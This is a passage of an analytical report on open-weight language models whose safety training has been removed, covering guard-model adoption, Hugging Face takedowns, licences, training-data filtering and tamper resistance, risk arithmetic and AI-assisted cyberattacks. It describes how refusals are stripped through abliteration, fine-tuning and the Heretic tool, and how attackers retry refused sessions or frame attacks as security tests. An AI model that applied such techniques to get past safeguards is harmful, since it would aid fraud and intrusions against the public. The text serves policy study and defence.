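These counts are an even less reliable guide to the number of deployers. The figure for NeMo Guardrails includes downloads by automated tests, which may reinstall the library whenever a programmer changes the code. LLM Guard still had a quarter of a million monthly downloads in June 2026, more than a year after its last release. Many of those probably came from existing software that reinstalls it automatically. They would still be a sign of use, but a hundred companies could generate as many downloads as ten thousand companies.

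Developers can also install a library without running a guard model. They can use NeMo Guardrails to keep a chatbot off politics or make it follow a fixed script, and LLM Guard to stop an application from leaking private data.

### What open-source applications contain

A better method would be to search public code for the names of guard models, then check which applications turn one on by default. Nobody seems to have published such a search, but two studies of open-source projects are similar enough to be useful.

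*Rising Fast, Prone to Risk*, by Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, examined 89 applications with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. It recorded 17 features of each, including how users log in and whether the application keeps logs. Content filters weren't among the 17, so the study doesn't show how many applications have one.

It does show how many applications might need a guard model. Of the 89, 54 can run a model locally, most often through Ollama, and 52 of the 89 are for a single user only. In a single-user application, a guard would mainly block answers to the owner's own questions. The other 37 can serve several people, and seven of those have public demonstration sites, where a guard would make more sense. But fewer than a quarter of all the projects control who can do what, and two of the multi-user applications have no access control at all. Developers who haven't added basic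 protections such as passwords are unlikely to have added a guard model.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for safeguards in the code, settings and documentation of 157 agent projects, which let a model run commands, edit files or browse the web. At least 143 projects require approval or authorisation for some actions, and at least 107 can confine the agent to a restricted part of the computer. Many also have rules about permitted actions or hide passwords from the model.

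Dai and colleagues don't list content filters among the main kinds of safeguard they report. They built their categories from what they found in the projects, so if many projects used content filters, those filters would probably have had their own category. This is fairly good evidence that guard models are uncommon in popular open-source agents, but much weaker evidence that the developers are careless. The worst thing a coding agent is likely to do is delete files or leak a password, and a model trained to recognise hate speech wouldn't prevent either.

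Only eight of the 157 projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. This suggests that Prompt Guard's million downloads don't reflect widespread worry about such attacks.

Anyone who searches public code for guard models will need to read more than a few files per project. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) looked for protections against runaway costs in programs that connect agents to outside tools. A scan of selected files found them in 1.9% of 3,830 repositories, but a full reading of the code in a random sample of 95 found them in 17 (17.9%), 16 of which the scan had missed. Even a full reading would miss a guard that a company adds only when it installs the software on its own servers.

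### What companies say they do

Surveys can include companies whose code is private, but many measure how much people care about safety rather than which safety tools they have installed. In 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues collected 110 responses from members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that supports open AI. Respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10. Meta and IBM, which both publish guard models, led the survey, and Alliance members are probably more interested in safety than most deployers. At least one respondent used a guard model, IBM's Granite Guardian, which appears among the tools respondents wrote in.

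Three surveys from security companies asked about practice, and their answers range from 7% to 54%.

| Sponsor | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Organisations, 73% of which had deployed AI tools | Enforcing security and policy in real time | 7% |
| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Broad use of controls such as output filtering | 17% |
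| Pynt | 250 respondents | "LLM security fully deployed" | 54% |

The figures differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. The term in Pynt's *GenAI Application Security Report Overview* is so broad that a company with a good firewall could claim full deployment. Netskope's *AI Security Report* (2026) covers the governance of AI tools in general, including how staff use them. All three sponsors sell security products, so they benefit when companies appear unprotected.

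Check Point asked the question closest to whether companies run guard models. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls report finds* describes the early 2026 survey. The 17% had broadly deployed controls that operate on their AI applications as they run. These controls included checking inputs and limiting which tools a model can use, so a company could qualify without a guard model. A company that filters only one of its five chatbots might not qualify, because its filter isn't broadly deployed.

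In the same survey, 70% of organisations ran generative AI in live applications. If all the organisations with broad controls were among that 70%, about 24% of the organisations that need such controls had them. The survey also found that 45% had written rules for AI security, but only 14% enforced and audited them.

### What companies have set up

The best figure comes from companies' actual settings. Orca Security, which sells software that inspects customers' cloud accounts, collected data from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Its *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) found that 57.1% of those using Amazon Bedrock had configured no guardrails, so 42.9% had at least one. One headline in the report applies the 57.1% figure to organisations that run agents, but the count covers all the Bedrock users in the data.

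The 42.9% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many companies filter harmful content. Bedrock's guardrails can also check whether an answer matches its source documents, and some companies may use them only for that. Others may have set up a guardrail for one application but not for the rest. Orca's customers also pay for security, so they may be more likely than other companies to use guardrails. On the other hand, some of the 57.1% may run their own filter, which wouldn't appear in their Bedrock settings.

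43% is high compared with other optional protections. Orca Security found that between 2% and 13% of organisations, depending on the AI service they used, had chosen to manage their own encryption keys. Many companies will apparently add a filter when their cloud provider offers one in a menu they already use.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own servers have no such menu and must install a guard themselves, so their adoption rate is probably lower than 43%. Their need for a guard is greater, though, if nobody else is filtering their models' replies.

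### What deployers use instead

Commercial filtering services are the most common kind of guardrail in business products, according to *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which names OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails but gives no count. These services can protect open-weight models too, because the application only has to send them the text. But a clinic that runs a local model to keep patients' questions private has a reason to prefer a guard on its own machine, because using a commercial service would mean sending those questions to another company.

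Most closed models rented through a programming interface come with some built-in safeguards, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts. A company that switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one to save money may therefore lose a filter it didn't know it had.

The simplest substitute for a guard model is a system prompt that tells the model what to refuse. It takes a few minutes to write and needs no extra memory. But it works only if the model follows it, and the edited Qwen described earlier largely didn't. No one has counted how many deployers write such instructions. SentinelOne could perhaps repeat its scan of exposed servers to look for prompts that tell models to be careful.

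Some deployers rely only on the refusals that came with the model. That is reasonable for a tool that sorts invoices, where harmful requests would be unusual and the model would probably refuse them anyway. It is riskier for a company that has fine-tuned its model and not checked whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### Who has a reason to add one

Respondents to the AI Alliance survey gave legal concerns as their main reason for caring about safety, followed by regulation and then customer satisfaction, and some also mentioned competition. François and colleagues add that where the law is unsettled, fear for its reputation often leads a company to act. These reasons apply mainly to organisations with a reputation, customers and money to lose, rather than to someone running a model at home with no customers. A bank, for example, could be sued or end up in the news if its chatbot gave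 a customer instructions for fraud.

Regulation puts limited pressure on deployers to run a guard model. Laws on child abuse material and copyright can force a deployer to control what its system produces. The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, but many ordinary chatbots fall outside those categories. TechInformed says these rules apply from December 2027, while Orca Security gives August 2026, the date in the original law.

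Meta's licensing policy for Llama 3.2 doesn't require deployers to run a guard model, though it forbids people to remove safety measures or hide known dangers from users. A company can therefore offer Llama to the public with no filter and still comply, if it respects the other terms.

Even services that sell uncensored chat may want a guard model for some purposes. An erotic role-play site can't use one that blocks all sexual content, but it has strong legal reasons to block sexual content involving children. Llama Guard 3 treats these as separate hazards, so the operator could remove the general sexual content category and keep the one for children. Muah.AI, which had trouble with users who disguised prompts for sexual content involving children, might benefit if the guard could recognise the disguises.

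Deployers who have a reason to run a guard may still decide against it. Two thirds of the AI Alliance respondents had never seen a use of AI that they considered too risky to deploy, so many may not have thought a guard necessary. Better guardrails were also among the things respondents most wanted, after better safety tests and automated attacks for finding weaknesses, so some deployers may have found the available guards inadequate.

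Guard models can also be awkward to install. François and colleagues describe safety tools that duplicate each other and often don't work together, which adds to the time and cost of using them. For example, Mozilla.ai's guardrail library supports Llama Guard 3 but leaves out Llama Guard 4 because the newer model also handles images and needs additional software. Developers who rely on the library have to use the older guard or connect the newer one by hand.

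Better tools would help the clinic and the bank, which already have reasons to want a guard. They would make no difference to someone who runs a model to write scam letters, because that person profits from leaving the guard out and the harm falls on the victims.

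## What can model hubs and developers do to keep safety in place?

Model hubs can delete models whose safety measures have been removed, or make them harder to find, and developers can forbid such changes in their licences. These measures do nothing about copies that people already have. Developers can also try to build models that stay fairly safe after editing, and the most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

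### Hugging Face's rules

It isn't clear whether Hugging Face allows models whose safety measures have been removed. The most relevant clause of its content policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

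Whether Hugging Face's policy allows a model stripped of its safeguards depends largely on the word "designed". Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for attacks. On that reading, the policy allows a general-purpose stripped model, even one that will write malware on request, but not a model that its maker offers as a hacking tool. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* takes the stricter view that uploading any uncensored model violates the policy.

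Another rule could cover many more models. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most abliterated models, because abliteration disables nearly all refusals together. But ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users, so it may not bind anyone else.

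Hugging Face could ban models stripped of their safety measures under its existing rules. It reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories if advances in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. It can delete a model, block access to it or close the maker's account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* describes a milder option, unranking, which presumably leaves the model online but makes it less prominent.

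Hugging Face doesn't look for stripped models itself and steps in only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. To report a repository, a user picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion, so the model's maker and fans can see the complaint. This may discourage some people from reporting.

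### One model removed, others left up

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that Audnai had made and marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai was still on the site in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. It had the same name as the deleted model, minus the words "for offensive cyber".

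Hugging Face hadn't consistently judged models by their advertised purpose, though doing so would explain these two decisions. Stokel-Walker found several other models that their makers marketed for offensive hacking. The makers of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and kept others. It may have kept the others because nobody had reported them.

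Makers can easily get around a rule about advertising by changing a model's name and description but not its weights. Stripped models would then be a little harder for criminals to identify, but also harder for researchers to track, since every census of them relies heavily on what uploaders disclose.

The code-sharing site GitHub has a clearer policy on material that both attackers and defenders can use. It allows posting malware and exploits for research, but in rare cases of very widespread abuse it may restrict access to an item to disrupt an attack in progress. This could help if attackers need to keep fetching a program from GitHub, but it would help less with a model, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights doesn't need the hub again.

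Hugging Face has also struggled with image generators, where the harm is often more obvious. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's investigation, which found that seven of the nine top image tools it tested would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. It also found that only 3% of tools had any moderation. If tools like these stay up, Hugging Face probably isn't checking text models very closely either.

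### Warning labels

Developers can add a "Not For All Audiences" tag to a repository, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* presents as a way to spare people violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. Visitors to the page see a pop-up that they can dismiss with one click, and users can turn these pop-ups off in their settings. The tag helps people avoid coming across a model by accident, but it doesn't stop those who want it. Someone who downloads the model through another program may never see the warning.

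Lin and colleagues found this tag on 16.5% of the models on their uncensored list. Models for sexual role-play made up 30% of the list, so at least 45% of the role-play models did not have the tag.

### Nvidia's planned purchase

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. The purchase still needs approval from regulators, although some articles describe it as complete. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), the companies hope to complete it in the first half of 2027, and Hugging Face would remain independent. For now, Nvidia has no control over which models the site deletes.

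### What the licences require

People who modify a model also have to follow its licence, and some licences restrict what they can do with it.

| Licence | Examples | Main conditions | Removing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss, Gemma 4, many Qwen models | Include the licence, keep copyright notices, mark changed files | Allowed |
| Gemma terms of use | Gemma 3 and earlier | Obey Google's list of banned uses and pass it on with every copy | Bans attempts to get around safety filters |
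| Llama 3.2 community licence | Llama 3.2 | Obey Meta's list of banned uses, credit Llama, get separate permission if the product has over 700 million monthly users | Banned |

These conditions don't prevent anyone from editing the files. In its terms for the older Gemma models, Google reserves the right to restrict use remotely, but it can't do that to a model on someone's own computer. Licences also matter less as makers move to Qwen and newer Gemma models. Someone who abliterates Gemma 4 and uploads the result with the right notices doesn't break its licence, though they may break Hugging Face's rules.

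Developers can enforce a licence through the hub instead of suing an anonymous uploader. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices from anyone who believes a file infringes their intellectual property. If the uploader files a valid objection, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action. A court might still have to decide whether copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled.

Many commercial services ignore licences. Lin and colleagues traced the uncensored models behind 52 web applications to 98 open-weight models, and found that the applications breached the licences of at least 25 of them. These breaches don't necessarily concern safety. For example, hobbyists often forbid commercial use of their models, and most of the 52 applications charge users.

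### What remains after a takedown

Deleting a popular stripped model from its maker's account does little to stop people from getting it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, usually on other people's accounts, and argues that removing one repository leaves the rest of the network intact. Some copies are also in Ollama's registry, which Hugging Face doesn't control.

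The number of copies varies widely around that average, though, and many obscure models must have one copy or none. If Hugging Face deleted one of those models, the public might lose access to it, at least until someone who had downloaded it uploaded it again. But few people use such models, so losing them would make little difference.

The disappearance of one large account offers a partial test of what removing such accounts would do. Triangle104, the second-largest repackager in the 10a Labs census, has since vanished from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies of stripped models. The cause isn't public, and the owner may have deleted them. Other accounts had copied some of the same models. For instance, mradermacher had also repackaged the Mistral model that Venice commissioned. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the 936 had no other copy, or whether their users moved to another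 account.

The evidence from image models is better. Civitai, a hub that people use mainly for pornography, changed its rules in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. For *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, 404 Media used a list of the deleted models from researchers at the University of Zurich to find re-uploaded copies on Hugging Face.

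About 5,000 copies had therefore reappeared on another hub, at most a tenth of the number deleted. The rest may be on other sites or on people's own computers, but a person looking for one of these models on either of these two large hubs would usually not have found it.

### Copies outside the hubs

Some people have started to prepare for takedowns. In *LibreAGI*, Park (2026) examined a members-only site for sharing open-weight models through BitTorrent, a system in which users send each other pieces of a file directly, so the site doesn't have to store the models. Members earn credit for keeping files available, at four times the usual rate for a model that only one member is sharing.

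On 30 November 2026, LibreAGI's public catalogue listed 33 models, 23 of them abliterated. The collection came to about 936 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte hard drive. If the site closes, others could use the catalogue to rebuild the sharing network, as long as somebody still has the files.

LibreAGI is not yet evidence that stripped models survive a ban. Park found that all 30 Hugging Face repositories these models came from were still online, so members were protecting the models before any takedown had happened. Park also couldn't confirm that anyone was sharing the files. The site is much less convenient than Hugging Face because new members have to apply or be invited.

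LibreAGI at least nominally respects licences. It accepts only models under Apache 2.0, the similar MIT licence or Qwen's community licence, which excludes those under Meta's Llama licence. Of the 33 models, 30 belong to the Qwen family. Park found that the catalogue listed four as Apache 2.0, although their original pages said that the source model's licence applied. A restrictive licence may therefore discourage some organised groups from sharing a model, even if it doesn't stop individuals.

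### Where hubs still have influence

A hub can make stripped models less popular even if people can still get them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. But that takes more effort than downloading a finished model, and Woodward thinks it's unhelpful that Hugging Face offers such models to everyone.

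A hub could also have a large effect by acting against a few accounts, because the supply is concentrated. 10a Labs attributes 45% of the model repositories in its census to ten accounts, and a few accounts also receive most of the downloads. Hugging Face could rank these accounts' models lower in its search results or require users to request access to them. Ollama has even more influence over what beginners use, since the models in its official library are the easiest to install.

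If a hub restricts some accounts, other people could take over their work, because repackaging is largely automatic. A restriction would probably work best on users who pick a stripped model for convenience, since someone who wants help with malware has a stronger reason to keep looking.

Legitimate users would face the same obstacles. A security tester might have to wait for access, and a novelist might not find a suitable model. Blocking a whole account can also affect people who have no interest in stripped models. Nearly all of RichardErkhov's models are ordinary, for example, so deleting only the stripped copies would be much fairer than closing the account.

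### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since removing refusals leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, developers can try to keep that knowledge out from the start.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. They first searched the training data for specialist terms, which is fast enough to do for billions of documents. They then used a small AI model to select which of the documents containing those terms to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

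The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and then tried to teach the filtered ones the missing material. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, roughly the length of 2,500 books. Methods that developers apply after the main training run had generally failed to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

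However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them find it with a search tool. A person who already has the right documents could therefore get help understanding them. Filtering mainly protects against people who need the model to supply the knowledge. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing material from related science.

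The main drawback is for people with a good reason to ask about the missing subjects. A vaccine researcher can't recover the knowledge by removing refusals or proving who they are, because the model never learned it. They can give the model the relevant papers, but it may understand them less well because of gaps in its background knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much harder it is to filter out hacking skills. Constantin reported in October 2026 that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

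This probably happened because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. Finding and fixing a bug takes much of the same skill as exploiting one, so Moonshot couldn't remove the model's ability to hack without making it a worse programmer. Making a biological weapon depends more on specialist facts, which a developer can find and remove with less damage to the model's other abilities.

Filtering also doesn't stop people from removing the refusals. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the publication of the weights to 4 November, and Audnai was advertising an "unrestricted" version by 11 November. If it works as advertised, its users have a model that never learned some attack techniques but is still very good at hacking. This helps security testers, who lose little from the filtering.

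### Training a model to resist editing

Developers can also use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make safety training harder to undo. They repeatedly make a temporary copy of the model and attack it by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. After each attack, they measure how unsafe the copy has become and adjust the original model so that the next copy will be harder to make unsafe. Other training examples help the model keep its useful abilities.

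In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported that models trained to resist tampering kept their safeguards through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning meant to remove them. That would make removal more expensive for a hobbyist, but the method also made the models somewhat less capable in general.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) later re-examined this method and others in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that safeguards that survived one version of an attack could fail against a slightly different one, and warned that such tests can easily make a defence look more durable than it is. An attacker can keep trying new settings on a downloaded model, and the developer can't patch that copy.

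Other defences target abliteration in particular. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain at length why a request is harmful before refusing it. This spreads the refusal over many words, so erasing a single direction does less damage. After abliteration, these models' refusal rates fell by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

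This defence seems to require few resources, and the models performed about as well as before on general tests. But the researchers tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Someone who can't abliterate a model can fine-tune it instead, or use a tool like Heretic that tries many versions of the edit. The longer refusals may also irritate people whose requests were harmless.

Tamper-resistant training could cause problems for legitimate users if it made models hard to retrain for any purpose. A clinic, for example, might want to train a model to write up its notes. Developers therefore have to make harmful training difficult while keeping harmless training easy, even though harmless training can also weaken refusals.

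### Giving people less reason to remove refusals

Developers could also reduce demand for stripped models by making ordinary ones more useful. Weidmann, who created Heretic, says most of that demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Stokel-Walker's findings. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks.

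Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to let people customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. A nurse, for example, could then turn off refusals about overdoses but keep those about explosives. Current editing methods aren't precise enough to do this.

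## Does it matter if only a minority removes safety?

Models stripped of their safety measures probably receive between 1% and 9% of downloads of open-weight language models. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A small share means a small problem if harm grows with the number of unsafe uses, but it is a poor guide to the danger if one success by one person could cause a disaster. Official accounts of recent cyberattacks show attackers using open models, but they don't show that anyone had removed those models' safety measures.

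### Harm that adds up

The damage from fraud, spam and harassment is roughly proportional to their volume. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to open-weight models, and 4% go to models stripped of their safety measures, in line with a middling estimate of those models' share of downloads. In Sokhansanj's tests, stripped models complied with 80.0% of unsafe prompts and intact ones with 19.2%. At those rates, stripped models would answer 32 of the requests and intact ones about 184, for a total of 216. If nobody had stripped a model, the total would be 192, so stripping increases it by about 13%.

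But people who want help with fraud are more likely than others to look for a stripped model. If half of the 1,000 requests went to stripped models, the total would be 496, more than two and a half times the total without stripping. Additive harm therefore depends on the share of harmful requests that go to stripped models. Nobody has measured that share, and it could be much larger than stripped models' share of downloads.

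### When one success is enough

A single person who released an engineered pathogen could kill a great many people, even if everyone else used their models harmlessly. This is weakest-link harm, because the outcome depends on the most dangerous user.

Suppose there are 100,000 stripped deployments, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. These numbers are invented. Each deployment has a 0.99999 chance of causing no disaster. To find the chance that none of them does, multiply 0.99999 by itself 100,000 times, which gives about 0.37. The chance of at least one disaster is the remaining 63%. In general, for N deployments that each have an independent chance p:

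chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Stripped deployments | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 500,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

Halving the number of deployments from 100,000 to 50,000 lowers the chance from 63% to 39%, which is well worth doing but leaves a large risk. Halving a million deployments barely lowers it. With 10,000 deployments or fewer, halving the number roughly halves the risk, much as it would for additive harm.

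The chance depends on the number of stripped deployments and the danger of each one, not on their share of all deployments. It is 63% whether the 100,000 stripped deployments are 10% of a million or 1% of ten million. If open-weight models become ten times as popular and the stripped share stays the same, the number of stripped deployments also rises tenfold.

### What the calculation leaves out

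The formula assumes that the chances are independent, but they aren't, because many users run the same few models. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that current models are capable enough to help cause a disaster. If they are, each deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, and if they aren't, none can. The average chance per deployment is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one disaster is only 10%, and halving the number of deployments barely changes it. In this case, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the models would help far more than reducing the number of people who remove their safety measures.

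The calculation also treats all users alike, although most have no harmful aim. Suppose only 100 of the 100,000 want to cause a disaster, each has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, and nobody else poses any risk. The total risk is again about 63%. Now suppose a model hub made stripped models harder to find, and half of all users gave up. The risk would stay at about 63% if all 100 persisted, but would fall to about 40% if 50 of them gave up.

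Those 100 people may not need to get a stripped model from a hub, since free tools can remove the refusals from a small model in minutes. The number of people who use stripped models today is therefore a poor estimate of how many could. If a hub deleted every stripped model, it would probably still stop people who lack the skill or patience to strip one themselves, but nobody knows how many of the 100 that would be.

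### What does a stripped model add?

Defenders of open weights object to counting all harm done with a model as harm caused by it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. For example, a model that writes a scam letter adds little risk if the scammer could have copied the same letter from a website.

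*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates how serious it would be without open models, and examines the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had often skipped steps, which partly explains why researchers disagreed. They concluded that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but that there was too little research to tell for several kinds of misuse.

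Applying this method to stripped models requires choosing what to compare them with. Weidmann, who created Heretic, told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. That comparison is fair for questions with published answers, but a search engine can't write a new program and correct it until it works, and it doesn't encourage its users. Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism consortium NCITE told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, which worries Hunter more than the instructions do.

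The effect of stripping a model's safeguards, compared with leaving them in place, varies a great deal. It made a large difference to Llama 3 models, which had previously refused nearly all questions about biological weapons. GLM-5.3 had much weaker safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. If they are right, stripping GLM-5.3 makes it more convenient for an attacker but doesn't add much danger.

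Defenders also point to the benefits of open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. These are good arguments for publishing weights but weak ones for removing refusals, which hardly affect a cassava diagnosis. But a developer can't give the weights to the farmers without also giving them to people who will remove the refusals.

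Critics of open release emphasise that developers can't undo it. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can remove any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious. According to NPR, *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can be hard to tell legitimate from malicious uses once the weights are public. The two camps overlap, however. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the marginal-risk paper and the review by Casper and colleagues, which calls for better safeguards partly so that people can benefit from open models.

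Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is limited. If the harm is additive, a government can allow a release, watch what happens and tighten the rules if fraud increases. If the harm is weakest-link, the first clear evidence of marginal risk may be a disaster, and by then nobody can recall the model. It is therefore reasonable to demand strong evidence before restricting models over spam, but less so over pandemics.

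### How far open models trail closed ones

Capability affects marginal risk too. As long as the best closed models are well ahead, an open model with its safety measures removed can't do the most dangerous things that AI makes possible. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lead by finding how many days before each major open release a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on a combined index of tests.

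On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By then, the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measurements give longer gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average gap for 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. Mozilla gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index of hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

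| Source | What it measures | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined index, best open model in December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

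The private tests probably measure real ability better, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Even so, ten months is a short time to prepare for a new danger. Removing a model's safety measures adds little to the delay, since one account was advertising an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 within a week of the weights' release.

Defenders can use the delay if they know what is coming. Anthropic at first gave its hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, the same researchers reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was also strong at building complete attacks.

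The gap therefore delays the risk from stripped models but doesn't remove it. As open models improve, each stripped deployment becomes more dangerous, so the total risk grows even if the number of deployments stays the same. In the invented example, if the chance per deployment rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, only 10,000 deployments would produce the 63% risk.

### Open models in recent cyberattacks

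*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September 2026 software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to hosted models.

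The officials said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. They also said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This supports the defenders of open weights if marginal risk means new kinds of attack. But the NCSC also found that the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. The harm from ordinary break-ins largely adds up, so making familiar attacks cheaper can do a lot of damage.

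The most prominent of these tools is Artex, which takes a goal in plain language and directs AI models to carry out the steps of a break-in. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Artex's developer withdrew it in October, but copies kept spreading, and researchers found more than 1,600 exposed control panels in early November.

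Artex has no model of its own and can use open models or closed ones such as Claude and GPT. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators analysed. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when someone presents the job as a security test.

Johnson reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike similarly told a conference that the safeguards of older models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets a refusal can just start a new session and try again. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes of receiving very basic instructions.

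Open models can also exploit weaknesses before a fix reaches users, so even people who install every update promptly can be exposed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what each fix repaired and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

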